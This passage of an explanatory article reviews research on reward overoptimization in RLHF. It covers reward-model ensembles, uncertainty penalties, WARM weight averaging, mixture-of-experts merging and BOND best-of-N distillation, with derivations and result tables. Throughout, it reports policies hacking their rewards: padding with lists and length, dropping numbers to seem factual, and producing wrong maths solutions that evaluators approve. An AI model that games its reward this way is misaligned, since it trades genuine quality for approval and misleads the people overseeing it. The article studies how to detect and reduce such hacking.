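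Lists spread to roughly half of the Helpfulness responses when the policy was trained with any of three of the five individual reward models, and also when it was trained with the ensemble. On TL;DR, the policy trained with the ensemble doubled the length of both its summaries and the longest passage it copied from the post. On XSum/NLI, the summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers. Omitting numbers is an easy way to appear more factual, because a summary without them can't get the article's figures wrong. All the reward models gave higher scores to such summaries, which probably explains why ensembles helped little on that task.

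The summaries that raters preferred on TL;DR were slightly longer than the rejected ones and copied slightly more. The reward models had learned a real but weak tendency in the labels, and the policy exaggerated it far beyond anything in the data. The lists are harder to explain, because they were equally common among preferred and rejected responses. Perhaps the reward models learned to reward something that often accompanies lists, but the experiment doesn't show what it was.

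The models agree about these changes even though they disagree about which of 16 summaries is best. Ensembles tend to estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad examples in their training data, but to be overconfident far from it. A policy can move its responses into regions where all the models extrapolate in the same direction.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the training responses have between 50 and 150 words, and longer ones are slightly better. Five reward models learn to add 0.008, 0.009, 0.010, 0.011 and 0.012 points per word. Within the training range, the longest responses gain only 0.8 to 1.2 points over the shortest, an effect that other differences between responses easily hide. But if a response has 1,000 extra words, all five models reward the extra length, by amounts ranging from 8 to 12 points. The standard deviation grows to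 1.6 points, but the average bonus is 10, so the mean minus the standard deviation still rises by 8.4. The minimum rises by 8.

### How much averaging can remove

A simple formula shows the limit. Suppose that each reward model's error has a variance of 1 and that the errors of any two models have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the average error of M models is the sum of M variances and M(M − 1) covariances, divided by M²:

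variance = [M + M(M − 1)ρ] / M² = ρ + (1 − ρ)/M

With independent errors, five models would reduce the variance to 0.2. With a correlation of 0.6, they reduce it only to 0.68, and even infinitely many models would leave it at 0.6. Making the models more different reduces the variance more than adding models does. Five models with a correlation of 0.3 reduce it to 0.44, which is lower than any number of models with a correlation of 0.6 can reach. This fits the results of Eisenstein and colleagues, whose pretrain ensembles did better than fine-tune ensembles of the same size.

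Gao and colleagues' analysis of noise implies that when a single model's error has the same variance as true quality, half of every point gained by selection is real improvement. With five models whose errors have a correlation of ρ = 0.6, the share rises to 1/1.68, or about 60%, and with infinitely many it is 62.5%.

Each model's error has a shared part with variance ρ and an individual part with variance 1 − ρ. Averaging the scores reduces only the individual part. Disagreement also reflects only the individual part, because subtracting one model's score from another's cancels the shared part. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) derives this result in a more general form. A penalty on disagreement, however large, therefore can't remove an error that all the models share.

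A low measured correlation between reward models' errors doesn't rule out a shared hack, because the formula describes an average response, while training pushes the policy toward unusual ones. Two reward models' errors may be modestly correlated across ordinary responses even if both models overrate lists. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* cites a related finding that the correlations between pairs of models in a group don't show how often all of them fail together.

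*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) makes the more favourable assumption that an ensemble's members are independent draws, for example from different training runs. Under that assumption, it proves a rate at which the ensemble's results approach those of a perfect reward as members are added. Separate runs can still share a bias if their labels do, and in that case adding more runs only brings the ensemble closer to a biased average.

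### A more optimistic experiment

Two months before *Helping or Herding?*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) were more hopeful in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, reporting that cautious ensembles "practically eliminate" overoptimization in best-of-N sampling. They followed Gao and colleagues' design, with a gold reward model of 7 billion parameters in place of human raters. In some experiments they reversed 25% of the labels at random to imitate disagreement between people.

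They trained five reward models on identical data, varying the random initial values of the final layer and the order of the examples. In the terms of Eisenstein and colleagues, these were fine-tune ensembles. They compared the mean with two cautious rules. One takes the minimum, and the other, called uncertainty-weighted optimization, subtracts a multiple of the variance:

score = mean − w × variance

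With reward models of 44 million parameters, all three rules improved the final best-of-N result over a single model, by about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. Coste and colleagues sampled up to 12,500 responses per prompt, a KL divergence of about 8.4 nats, and saw no decline in quality with either cautious rule. The mean did overoptimize when the labels were noisy, as one would expect if a single model that scores a response too highly can raise the average.

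Under reinforcement learning, the cautious rules alone only reduced the decline, but adding a small KL penalty of 0.01 eliminated it. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which noticeably reduced the quality of the policy. An ensemble of four or five reward models was usually enough, and most reasonable values of w worked.

The two papers contradict each other less than their conclusions suggest. Eisenstein and colleagues tested best-of-N only up to about 3 nats, so they have no evidence against Coste and colleagues' best-of-N result, which extends much further. Both groups found that ensembles alone don't prevent the decline under reinforcement learning. They disagree about whether combining an ensemble with a modest KL penalty solves the problem.

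The difference probably comes mainly from the source of the labels. In the experiment by Coste and colleagues, the gold model's scores are correct by definition. If it overrates long answers, those answers count as better, and a policy that writes them appears to have improved. Random label errors also don't favour any particular feature. Human raters, however, share tendencies such as a liking for length, and every reward model trained on their labels can learn them. A synthetic experiment is therefore much better suited to measuring the individual errors that ensembles reduce than to revealing shared ones.

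Eisenstein and colleagues also object to how the earlier experiment compared policies. Coste and colleagues tracked reward and KL during a training run, and a policy partway through training may not yet produce the highest-scoring responses possible at its KL. Training to convergence at each KL penalty gives the policy more opportunity to learn to produce them.

Coste and colleagues found that taking the minimum score was effective, while Eisenstein and colleagues found it inferior overall. This may be because Coste's experiment used small models and noisy labels, and a cautious score is more useful when the individual models make large errors.

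Researchers have looked for ensembles that need less compute, since five reward models have to score every response and a pretrain ensemble also requires five pretraining runs. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) gave one network three final layers, each producing a score. Under reinforcement learning with a synthetic gold model, this did about as well as three complete reward models, so the separately fine-tuned models presumably weren't very different from one another, as Gleave and Irving suspected. But sharing almost the whole network can make an ensemble less resistant to hacking. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which ensembles of LoRA adapters, which are small trainable additions throughout the network, resisted hacking better than ensembles of final layers. Weight averaging avoids the extra scoring by merging the models into one.

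### Penalties on uncertainty since 2024

Subtracting a multiple of the variance leaves open how large the multiple should be. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive an answer by imagining an adversary who can shift belief toward the lower scores but pays a KL cost for doing so. If the adversary's cost has the same coefficient λ as the policy's KL penalty, the worst case is

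effective reward = −λ × log(average of exp(−score / λ))

The formula approaches the mean as λ grows and the minimum as λ approaches zero. If the scores follow a normal distribution, it equals the mean minus the variance divided by 2λ. The rules that Coste and colleagues compared are therefore special cases or approximations of this formula. A weak KL penalty lets a policy change more to exploit an error, so it makes sense that the formula gives more weight to low scores as λ falls.

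The approximation can be much too severe when one score is far from the others. For the answer that one model scored at 8.0 in the earlier table, the exact formula with λ = 1 gives −0.3. The variance version gives −6.0, although no model scored the answer below −0.6. With only five members, the variance estimate is also poor, and Hahami and colleagues put its typical relative error at about 71%. They still recommend the variance version as a default for small ensembles, because finer details of the distribution are even harder to estimate. Their paper is theoretical and includes no training experiments.

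In the length example, a variance penalty with w = 0.5, the value Coste and colleagues used for best-of-N, would let the reward rise until the answer was 4,000 words longer. With λ = 0.05, Hahami and colleagues' formula sets the multiple at 10, and the reward would peak at 200 extra words. But the same penalty would take about 1.5 points from the good answer in the table, whose five scores differ only moderately, and leave it with a negative total. And if all five models had learned to add exactly 0.010 points per word, no multiple would reduce the reward for length.

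All these penalties depend on disagreement between reward models being related to error, and the evidence for that relationship is mixed. Gleave and Irving found weak correlations, but Lou, Yan and colleagues (2024) report in *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model* that predictions with low uncertainty were far more reliable. Both findings may be correct, since even a weak correlation across all responses can leave a clear difference in reliability between the most and least certain predictions.

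*RewardUQ* compared four ways of estimating uncertainty, including two types of ensemble, on reward models built from the Qwen 3 language models. No method was consistently best. The model's size and starting point mattered more than the choice of method, and methods that kept the underlying network fixed did much better when that network had already been trained as a reward model. Increasing model size brought diminishing gains, apparently because larger models were more overconfident. The researchers used a fixed benchmark and deliberately left out reinforcement learning, so the results don't show how reliable the estimates remain once a policy begins to exploit them.

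Low disagreement during training can be misleading when the reward models share the same errors. In their noisy-label experiment, Coste and colleagues found that disagreement grew about 2.5-fold when the policy maximized the mean score, but only by about 20% with the variance penalty. The penalty kept the policy away from responses the models disagreed on, but not from those they agreed on and were wrong about.

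*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) has the largest reported reduction in hacking, with up to 93.6% fewer incidents. Its method lowers rewards when value estimates in an ensemble disagree or when simulated annotators do. The experiments used grid worlds and simulated robots, not language models. The method also assumes that the typical size of the reward's error is bounded by a function that rises with uncertainty. Shared hacks such as the growth in lists violate that assumption, because the error can be large where uncertainty is low.

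Maths problems offer a cleaner test for language models, because researchers can check the answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a policy to solve GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, using language models' judgements of its solutions instead of the correct answers. With a single evaluator, accuracy improved at first, then collapsed as the policy learned to exploit the evaluator. Using several evaluators smoothed the reward curve but did not prevent the late collapse. The policy again found patterns of reasoning that led to wrong solutions but won approval from most of the evaluators, so the ensemble's reward kept rising while accuracy fell.

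Eisenstein and colleagues suggest measuring how far a response lies from the preference data, since disagreement between reward models doesn't reliably grow with that distance. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) takes a similar approach but measures distance from the supervised fine-tuned model's responses. It represents each response by the reward model's internal features and penalizes responses whose features are unusual for the fine-tuned model. The paper again justifies the penalty with a worst case. Among all the linear errors that would be small on the fine-tuned model's responses, it finds the one that would be largest on the new response. The size of that error grows in proportion to the new response's distance from the fine-tuned model's responses.

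Such a penalty can discourage a shared hack even when every reward model scores it highly, if the hack makes the features unusual. But a response can also be unusual because it is better than anything the fine-tuned model writes, and distance alone doesn't distinguish a better response from a hack. The KL penalty has the same weakness, although a distance based on the reward model's features ignores changes in wording that don't affect those features.

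## Can several reward models be merged into one more reliable model?

An ensemble has to score every response several times. WARM, short for weight averaged reward models, avoids this by averaging the models' parameters, or weights, into a single network. When Ramé and colleagues tested it on summarization, the merged model led to better summaries than a single reward model or a two-member ensemble, and it copied fewer of the wrong labels in its training data. Policies trained on it still hacked the reward, though later. Merging also can't remove a bias that all the models have learned.

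### How WARM merges reward models

As usual, each reward model starts as a copy of the supervised fine-tuned model with a new final layer. Ramé and colleagues first trained this layer alone while the rest of the network stayed fixed, a step called linear probing. They then fine-tuned M copies of the network on the same preference data, for 10,000 steps each, and averaged the results parameter by parameter:

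merged model = (φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_M) / M

Here φ₁ is the full list of the first reward model's parameters, φ₂ the second's, and so on.

Averaging identical models would achieve nothing, so the fine-tuning runs have to differ. Ramé and colleagues gave each run a different data order and varied the learning rate and the dropout rate, which is the share of the network that training switches off at random. They also started the runs from different checkpoints of the supervised fine-tuning, saved after 8,000, 10,000 and 12,000 steps. They call this Baklava, because in a diagram the runs fan out from one pretrained model and meet again in the average, forming a diamond like the pastry. The extra checkpoints require no extra training, since the fine-tuning passes through them anyway. Much earlier checkpoints would have produced inaccurate reward models.

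The researchers also tried averaging two checkpoints from a single reward model's training. This would save even more compute, but it improved accuracy less, because late checkpoints are too similar to each other and early ones are too inaccurate.

WARM still requires a separate fine-tuning run for each model it merges. However, developers often train several reward models with different settings just to pick the best, and merging uses the ones they would otherwise discard. Merging saves time over an ensemble later, when the reward model has to score every response the policy generates, because a merged model takes no longer to run than any other model of its size. *UMM-RM* reports that an ensemble of four 1.1-billion-parameter models took four times as long per batch as a single model.

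### Why averaging the parameters works

Averaging the weights of two neural networks usually produces a network that works badly. For example, a tiny reward model might have two internal units, one that measures accuracy and one that measures rudeness. The final layer gives them weights of 1 and −1, so the score is accuracy minus rudeness. A second model computes the same score, but its units are in the opposite order. In the average of the two, each unit measures half accuracy and half rudeness, and each output weight is (1 − 1)/2 = 0, so the merged model gives every response a score of 0.

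Networks trained separately from scratch can differ in this way across thousands of units. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), who averaged policies instead of reward models in the earlier paper *Rewarded soups*, note that attempts to match up the units before averaging had only moderate success. Giving both networks the same random starting values isn't enough either, because they can still drift apart during a long training run. Fine-tuning changes a network much less. Copies of one pretrained network start with every unit in the same role and usually stay close enough to keep it.

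Researchers call the resulting property linear mode connectivity. Two models have it if every blend of their parameters is at least as accurate as the same blend of their accuracies:

accuracy of [(1 − t)φ₁ + tφ₂] ≥ (1 − t) × accuracy of φ₁ + t × accuracy of φ₂

for every t between 0 and 1. If one model is right 76% of the time and the other 75%, for example, the model halfway between them must be right at least 75.5% of the time.

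When the models are close together, merging them is almost the same as averaging their scores. Let φ̄ be the midpoint between two models, and let δ be the step from there to the first model, so that the second lies at −δ. For small steps, the score changes roughly in proportion to the step:

score of φ₁ ≈ score of φ̄ + g·δ

score of φ₂ ≈ score of φ̄ − g·δ

where g is the gradient, the rate at which the score changes with each parameter. The two changes cancel, so the average of the two scores is approximately the score of the merged model. The remaining difference grows with the square of δ.

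This also explains the need for linear probing. A new final layer with random values causes large, misleading corrections to the rest of the network early in fine-tuning, which push the copies apart. According to slides by Ramé and colleagues, merging always matched or beat ensembling except when they skipped linear probing.

### Common features and rare ones

A merged reward model imitates an ensemble but runs faster. Ramé and colleagues argue that it is also better at ignoring features that only some of the models have learned. Their argument uses a simplified reward model in which one layer extracts features from a response and a second turns them into a score. Each training run learns a given feature with probability p. If it does, the first layer extracts the feature and the second gives it full weight. Otherwise, both layers ignore it.

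Suppose a share p of the reward models use a certain feature. An ensemble averages the models' final scores, so on average the feature keeps a share p of its full strength. Merging averages the models' weights in each layer separately. The merged first layer extracts the feature at strength p, and the merged second layer multiplies the result by p again, so the feature keeps only p² of its full strength.

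Suppose nine runs in ten learn to recognise a summary that covers the main point of a post, while only two in ten learn an accidental word pattern that helps fit wrong labels. An ensemble gives these features weights of 0.9 and 0.2, so the useful one counts 4.5 times as much. Merging the models squares the weights to 0.81 and 0.04, which raises the ratio to about 20.

These figures assume infinitely many models. With M models, there are M² ways to pair one model's first layer with another's second. M of them join two layers of the same model, which both use the feature with probability p. The rest join layers of different models, which both use it with probability p². The average weight is therefore

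p/M + (1 − 1/M)p²

| Chance that a run learns the feature | Ensemble | Two merged models | Six merged models | Infinitely many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.200 | 0.120 | 0.067 | 0.040 |
| 0.9 | 0.900 | 0.855 | 0.825 | 0.810 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ratio of the 0.9 row to the 0.2 row | 4.5 | 7.1 | 12.4 | 20.3 |

Merging does not weaken a feature that every run learns (p = 1), however many models are merged. A preference for longer answers may well be such a feature, and merging may even strengthen it relative to features that fewer runs learn. Compared with a genuine sign of quality that only half the runs learn, length counts twice as much in an ensemble and four times as much in a merged model.

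The theory also treats all rare features alike. Some runs might learn to spot a subtle factual error that others miss, and merging would suppress that skill just as it suppresses an accidental word pattern. Ramé and colleagues assume that rare features mostly serve to memorize noise.

They suggest that in a network with L layers the weight would be p to the power L. Taken literally, this means that with ten layers, a feature that nine runs in ten learn would keep only 35% of its weight. The argument is more convincing about the direction of the effect than about its size.

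### Accuracy on new summaries and wrong labels

Ramé and colleagues used TL;DR posts with summaries written by versions of GPT-3. PaLM-L, a large Google language model, supplied the labels. The reward models were versions of the much smaller PaLM-XXS. According to their slides, the reward models had 1 billion parameters, the policy had 8 billion, and the labeler had 340 billion.

To imitate distribution shift, "WARM: On the Benefits of Weight Averaged Reward Models" tested reward models on 92,000 pairs of summaries written by other models, some of which had already gone through reinforcement learning. Single reward models and merged pairs of models all chose the better summary about 76% of the time, with merging improving accuracy by less than one percentage point. Averaging two models' scores was about as accurate as merging the models.

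Ramé and colleagues also tested the claim about memorization. They swapped 25% of the training labels, so that the worse summary counted as the preferred one, and trained new pairs of reward models. They compared how often a merged pair and a two-member ensemble agreed with the labels. On the training examples with swapped labels, where agreement means having memorized a mistake, the merged models agreed less often than the ensembles, by up to about 6 percentage points. They also agreed slightly less often with the correct training labels. On new summaries, the merged models were usually more accurate than the ensembles, by at most about 2 percentage points.

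This fits the theory, since the merged models had kept less of what was peculiar to the training set, but the effect was modest. In the main example, the individual models, the merged model and the ensemble all reproduced between 45% and 49% of the swapped labels. A model that had learned nothing from those labels would agree with them only when its own judgement was wrong, which happened about 23% of the time on held-out summaries, so the merged model had still memorized many mistakes. Swapping the labels lowered accuracy on the held-out summaries from about 76% to 71%, and merging recovered only a small part of the loss.

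The swaps were also random, as in Coste and colleagues' noisy-label experiment, so each run had to memorize them in its own way. Merging should help most in this situation. Ramé and colleagues expect WARM to reproduce a bias that all the models share, such as a reliance on length.

### Better summaries and a later collapse

An accuracy gain of less than a point can accompany a much larger change in how a reward model scores the unusual responses that training pushes a policy toward.

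Ramé and colleagues used best-of-N sampling with up to 1,000 summaries per post, which corresponds to a KL divergence of about 5.9 nats. They scored the chosen summaries with a larger, separately pretrained reward model and called its score the control reward. WARM with two models did better than either model alone and better than an ensemble of the same two. The gains were larger with six models, reaching at most about 0.35 points over the best single model with clean labels and 0.6 with swapped labels, while the control rewards ranged from roughly 3 to 7.

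These experiments also showed how hard it is to choose a single reward model. With one of the policies, the reward model that ranked second in accuracy on the new summaries selected better responses than the one that ranked first. A developer who merges the models doesn't have to choose between them. The quality of the selected responses kept rising up to N = 1,000, so the best-of-N experiments didn't show whether WARM delays a decline.

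In reinforcement learning, the control reward rose at first and then collapsed with every reward model, including the merged ones. Averaging more models, up to ten, delayed the collapse, but the peak stopped rising after six. Ramé and colleagues suspect this is because they added models in order of accuracy, so the last four were the least accurate.

The best WARM policy, trained for 3,500 steps with six merged reward models, won 79.4% of comparisons with a policy trained for 3,000 steps on the best single reward model. PaLM-L judged the comparisons and had also supplied the training labels. Both policies almost always beat the supervised fine-tuned model they started from. The slides give win rates of 99.8% with WARM and 98.5% with a single reward model, so only the direct comparison shows a clear difference between them.

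The best KL penalty was lower for WARM than for a single model, because the policy could move further from its starting point before quality fell. But WARM still needs the penalty. At λ = 0.001, the weakest setting tested, policies drifted up to about 2,000 nats from their starting point and some control rewards dropped below zero. WARM therefore fixed reward hacking in two of the three senses, since it gave better responses and let the policy move further before quality peaked, but quality still declined after the peak.

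### Gaps in the comparison with ensembles

Ramé and colleagues compared WARM only with two-member ensembles because larger ones would have needed too much compute. The comparison at M = 2 is fair, and WARM did better in both best-of-N and reinforcement learning. They also reported results for six and ten merged models, but not for ensembles of those sizes. Eisenstein and colleagues and Coste and colleagues both tested ensembles of five. It is therefore unclear whether six merged models would beat a six-member ensemble, as the p² argument implies, or only match it with less compute.

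The comparison also used only the ensemble's average score. An ensemble can subtract a penalty when its members disagree, but a merged model returns only one score, so there is no disagreement to measure. The penalty's effect depends on the setting. In the Helpfulness experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues, with their largest reward models and weakest KL penalty, subtracting the standard deviation changed the final score from 2.65 to 2.69 for a pretrain ensemble and from 2.56 to 2.48 for a fine-tune ensemble. Coste and colleagues found much larger gains from cautious ways of combining scores, but they used smaller models and noisy labels.

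According to the WARM paper's appendices, Ramé and colleagues trained ten reward models, ranked them by accuracy on the 92,000 new pairs, and merged the top two, the top six or all ten. They reported accuracy on the same pairs used for the ranking. The ranking can't explain WARM's advantage over the single model in the comparison, because that model was also the best of the ten, and with that many pairs chance moves a measured accuracy by only about 0.14 percentage points.

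A bigger concern is that ranking the models requires labels on summaries like those the policy will write, which a developer may not have. In this study, PaLM-L could supply them cheaply. When Ramé and colleagues merged the models in random order or from worst to best, accuracy was lower than when they started with the best, until most of the ten were included.

The researchers also repeated the best-of-N test in the style of Gao and colleagues, using the control model to label the training data. WARM again did best. But they noticed that training on another reward model's labels changed how much the fine-tuned models differed from one another, so they relied mainly on labels from PaLM-L. Ensembles and merging both depend on those differences, so other experiments with a synthetic gold model may be affected too.

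### Models that can be merged are models that are alike

An ensemble works best when its members make different mistakes, but merging works only if the members remain similar. WARM's members must share an architecture and a pretraining run. Ramé and colleagues also gave them the same probed final layer and kept the learning rates within a narrow range. Each of these choices makes merging safer but also makes the models more likely to learn the same errors.

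The conflict is greatest over pretraining, because Eisenstein and colleagues got their best results from pretrain ensembles, whose members can't be merged. Baklava partly avoids this problem by starting from different checkpoints, but those checkpoints all come from one fine-tuning run on one pretrained model.

Eisenstein and colleagues' results for TL;DR give a rough idea of how much is lost. The table shows the average score their larger judge gave to policies trained with the weakest KL penalty, λ = 0.01. WARM's models are like those in the fine-tune ensembles.

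| Size of each reward model | Fine-tune ensemble | Pretrain ensemble | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million parameters | −1.31 | −0.82 | 0.49 |
| 770 million | 1.56 | 2.04 | 0.48 |
| 3 billion | 2.36 | 2.37 | 0.01 |

Sharing a pretraining run lowered the score by about half a point with the two smaller model sizes. It barely lowered the score with the largest, which is encouraging for WARM. However, scores with the largest models were still rising as the penalty weakened, so a difference might have appeared under stronger optimization. These results are also for ensembles, so they give only an indirect estimate of the effect on merged models.

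Most developers can't pretrain a language model five times, so their realistic alternative to WARM is a fine-tune ensemble, which has the same lack of variety and takes longer to run.

### How WARM has done in other groups' tests

In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested WARM on general instructions instead of summaries. They trained Gemma2-2B, a small open model from Google, for one pass through the data, then had DeepSeek-V3 compare its answers with those of the supervised fine-tuned model. The table's win rates are adjusted for length.

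| Reward used in training | Win rate | Length of answers, relative to the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| One reward model | 0.1% | 2.2 times |
| One reward model, log-sigmoid of the score | 47.6% | 1.7 times |
| WARM | 60.7% | 1.2 times |
| One reward model, scores rescaled by their running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 1.3 times |
| One reward model, Preference as Reward | 70.8% | 1.3 times |

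WARM prevented a complete collapse, so its benefit isn't limited to Google's models or to summarization. But two methods that only transform the scores of one reward model did better. Preference as Reward, which Fu and colleagues propose, replaces the score with the Bradley-Terry probability that the response beats one from the starting model. A response that scores 3 points higher gets a reward of 0.95, and one that scores 6 points higher gets 0.998, so the policy gains almost nothing by pushing an already high score further. The method doesn't correct the reward model's mistakes, but it reduces the reward for exploiting them.

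Fu and colleagues attribute part of the collapse to the training algorithm. It trains a second network, the critic, to predict the reward, and the critic becomes unstable when rewards grow very large. WARM may have helped partly by giving less extreme scores. The 0.1% figure also comes from a policy trained well past its best, because all the policies trained for the same length of time. The transformation doesn't change the reward model itself, so developers could also apply it to a merged model.

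Ramé and colleagues suggested that WARM could also combine reward models trained on different data, such as labels from different groups of people or from different times. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tried something similar in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. In each of four training rounds, they had a 7-billion-parameter gold model label the current policy's responses to 1,000 instructions, and they trained a new reward model. The policy then learned from the newest reward model alone, from the mean or minimum score of all the reward models so far, or from a single model made by averaging their parameters.

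Averaging the parameters worked about as well as the two kinds of ensemble. Pooling the labels from all rounds to train one reward model made a much bigger difference. Some overoptimization remained after four rounds with every design. Wolf and colleagues didn't follow WARM's recipe exactly, because they gave each new reward model a random final layer instead of a shared, probed one. Their results still suggest that a developer who has several sets of labels should combine the data before considering combining the models.

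### Merging parts of one model

*UMM-RM* (2025) gets its variety from inside a single network. It uses a mixture of experts, in which some layers contain several parallel subnetworks (experts) and a router chooses a few of them for each piece of text. The experts in each of these layers start as eight copies of the original layer from the fine-tuned language model. One expert is always active and has a fixed weight of 0.75. The router picks two, four or six of the other seven, and the ones it picks share the remaining 0.25.

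After the model is trained on preference data, the method averages the eight experts in each layer into one ordinary layer. The always-active expert keeps its weight of 0.75, and a short calibration on 1,000 preference pairs sets the weights of the others. All the experts start as identical copies, so they meet WARM's main condition for merging. Training took about two hours, compared with one for a single reward model and four for an ensemble of four. The merged model scored responses as fast as a single reward model.

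In reinforcement learning with reward models of 1.1 billion parameters, the versions with four or six routed experts generally led to higher gold scores than WARM and four-member ensembles. With these versions, the gold score still fell after its peak but ended well above the score with a single reward model. Most comparisons of the final policies by GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, ended in ties. The policy trained with the six-expert version beat the one trained on the ensemble mean on 22.0% of prompts, lost on 17.6% and tied on the rest.

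This is weak evidence that the method improves on WARM. The WARM baseline merged only three models, whereas Ramé and colleagues got their best results with six. The gold model was trained on the same preference data as the models it evaluated, so it may share some of their errors. Some of the single reward models used for comparison were also poor. One did worse than guessing in a separate accuracy test, picking the preferred response in only 38.6% of pairs on a harmlessness dataset.

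The same experiments give some reason to doubt merging. The policy trained with the unmerged six-expert model had a gold score that generally kept rising throughout training, while the score with the merged version reached a higher peak and then declined. The pattern isn't consistent, because the merged version did better with four experts. But a merged model only approximates the average of its parts, and a policy may be able to exploit the difference.

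Other researchers have tried to make a single reward model more robust. *Energy-Based Reward Models for Robust Language Model Alignment* (2025) compares such a method with a plain reward model and with ensembles at several KL penalties. The energy-based model led to higher gold scores in every setting and delayed hacking considerably. Among the ensembles, the plain mean did better than the two cautious rules, which somewhat supports WARM's reliance on averaging. Policies trained with each method eventually hacked the reward.

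## Does training a model to imitate best-of-N selection reduce hacking?

Ensembling and merging aim to produce a better reward model. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) leaves the reward model as it was and changes how the policy learns from it. BOND is short for best-of-N distillation, where distillation means training a model to reproduce the output of a slower procedure. Best-of-N sampling increases reward a lot with little KL divergence, but it has to generate N responses for every answer. A policy trained with BOND generates only one, which should look like the one best-of-N would have picked.

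BOND rewards a response for its rank among other responses and ignores its raw score. Sessa and colleagues conjecture that this makes the reward harder to hack, but their experiments don't test the conjecture. Ranks do limit how much one extreme score can change the policy. However, the practical version of BOND keeps raising the standard a response has to beat, which gradually removes the limit.

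### How best-of-N changes the odds

Suppose we rank all the responses that the reference policy might write to a prompt by their reward scores. A response's quantile, q, is the share of responses that score no higher. The winner of best-of-N has a quantile below q only if all N responses do, which happens with probability q^N. The derivative of q^N gives the density of the winner's quantile. A single random response is equally likely to land at any quantile, so best-of-N multiplies the probability of a response at quantile q by

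N × q^(N−1)

With N = 8, a median response (q = 0.5) becomes 0.06 times as likely as before, a response at q = 0.9 becomes 3.8 times as likely, and the best response becomes 8 times as likely. The break-even point is about q = 0.74, so best-of-8 makes roughly the bottom three quarters of responses less likely.

This derivation assumes that the N draws are all different. Without that assumption, the probability of selecting a response is the share of responses that score no higher than it, raised to the Nth power, minus the share that score strictly lower, raised to the Nth power (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026, *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*). If a model has only two equally likely outputs, best-of-8 returns the better one with probability 1 − 0.5⁸ = 0.996, about twice its original probability rather than 8 times. Sessa and colleagues derived an equivalent formula but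 found that the correction made little difference in practice. Under either formula, best-of-N makes a response at most N times as likely as it was under the reference policy.

### Reinforcement learning on ranks

Recall that the best policy under a KL penalty weights the reference policy's responses by exp(reward / λ). Since q^(N−1) is the same as exp((N−1) × log q), the best-of-N distribution is the exact solution of a reinforcement learning problem with

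reward = log q and λ = 1/(N − 1)

Choosing N amounts to choosing the strength of the KL penalty. Best-of-2 corresponds to a penalty of 1, and best-of-8 to a penalty of 1/7.

Sessa and colleagues base their conjecture about hacking on two properties of the log quantile. First, it depends only on the order of the scores, so doubling them all or adding a constant to them doesn't change it. Second, it is much steeper at the bottom than at the top, so the policy gains more by avoiding bad responses than by perfecting good ones. Moving from q = 0.01 to q = 0.02 adds 0.69 to the reward, as much as moving from the median to the best response, while moving from q = 0.9 to the top adds only 0.11.

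Nobody can score every possible response, so BOND estimates a response's quantile by sampling from the reference policy and calculating the share of samples that score no higher. The summarization experiments used 16 samples per prompt, which makes the estimate coarse for high-scoring responses. A response at the 99th percentile outscores all 16 samples about 85% of the time, and then gets the same estimate as the best possible response. Sessa and colleagues also trained a network to predict the quantile directly, and it worked about as well as sampling.

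A theorem by Pukdee and colleagues implies a third way to get such a reward. Suppose each preference pair compares the best of N responses with another response drawn at random. With unlimited data, a Bradley-Terry reward model trained on these pairs gives a score equal to the logarithm of the best-of-N multiplier, which is (N − 1) × log q plus a constant. An ordinary reward model would then already give BOND's reward on a larger scale, with q measuring a response's rank according to whoever labelled the pairs.

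### Two ways to match a distribution

Training a policy to imitate best-of-N requires a measure of how far the policy is from the best-of-N distribution. KL divergence is one option, but its value depends on which of the two distributions the samples come from.

The forward KL averages over best-of-N's responses. A simple way to reduce it is to draw N responses from the reference policy and fine-tune the policy to imitate the highest-scoring one. The backward KL averages over the policy's own responses. Sessa and colleagues show that reducing it is equivalent to reinforcement learning with the log quantile as the reward and a KL penalty weight of 1/(N − 1).

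The two directions penalize different mistakes. In a hypothetical example, best-of-N returns each of two good answers, A and B, 49.95% of the time, and a bad answer, C, 0.1% of the time.

| Policy | Forward KL | Backward KL |
|---|---|---|
| Gives A, B and C equally often | 0.40 | 1.67 |
| Gives A 99.8% of the time, B and C 0.1% each | 2.76 | 0.68 |

Forward KL favours the first policy, which covers both good answers but is wrong a third of the time. Backward KL favours the second, which is almost always right but has nearly stopped giving B. BOND combines them in the Jeffreys divergence:

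(1 − β) × forward KL + β × backward KL

Sessa and colleagues compared β = 0, 0.5 and 1 on XSum news summaries, using a T5 policy and a T5 reward model for factual consistency. With N = 8, an equal mix of forward and backward KL (β = 0.5) reduced both divergences, whereas training on only one left the other higher. The mix also raised the log quantile about as much as backward KL alone, while forward KL alone raised it less. The results were similar with N = 4 and N = 16.

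### A standard that keeps rising

A large N causes practical problems. Each training example for the forward part needs N draws, and the formula raises the estimated quantile to the power N − 1, which magnifies any error in the estimate. Mistaking a quantile of 0.90 for 0.95 multiplies the target probability by 1.46 when N = 8 and by about 210 when N = 100. Sessa and colleagues also warn that too large an N will eventually cause overoptimization.

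To solve the practical problems, they use the fact that best-of-N applied to a best-of-N policy is best-of-N² of the original. The policy first learns to imitate best-of-2 of the reference policy. A copy of the resulting policy, called the anchor, then replaces the reference policy, and the policy learns to imitate best-of-2 of the anchor. After M such rounds of perfect imitation, the policy matches best-of-2^M of the original reference policy, without needing more than a few draws at a time.

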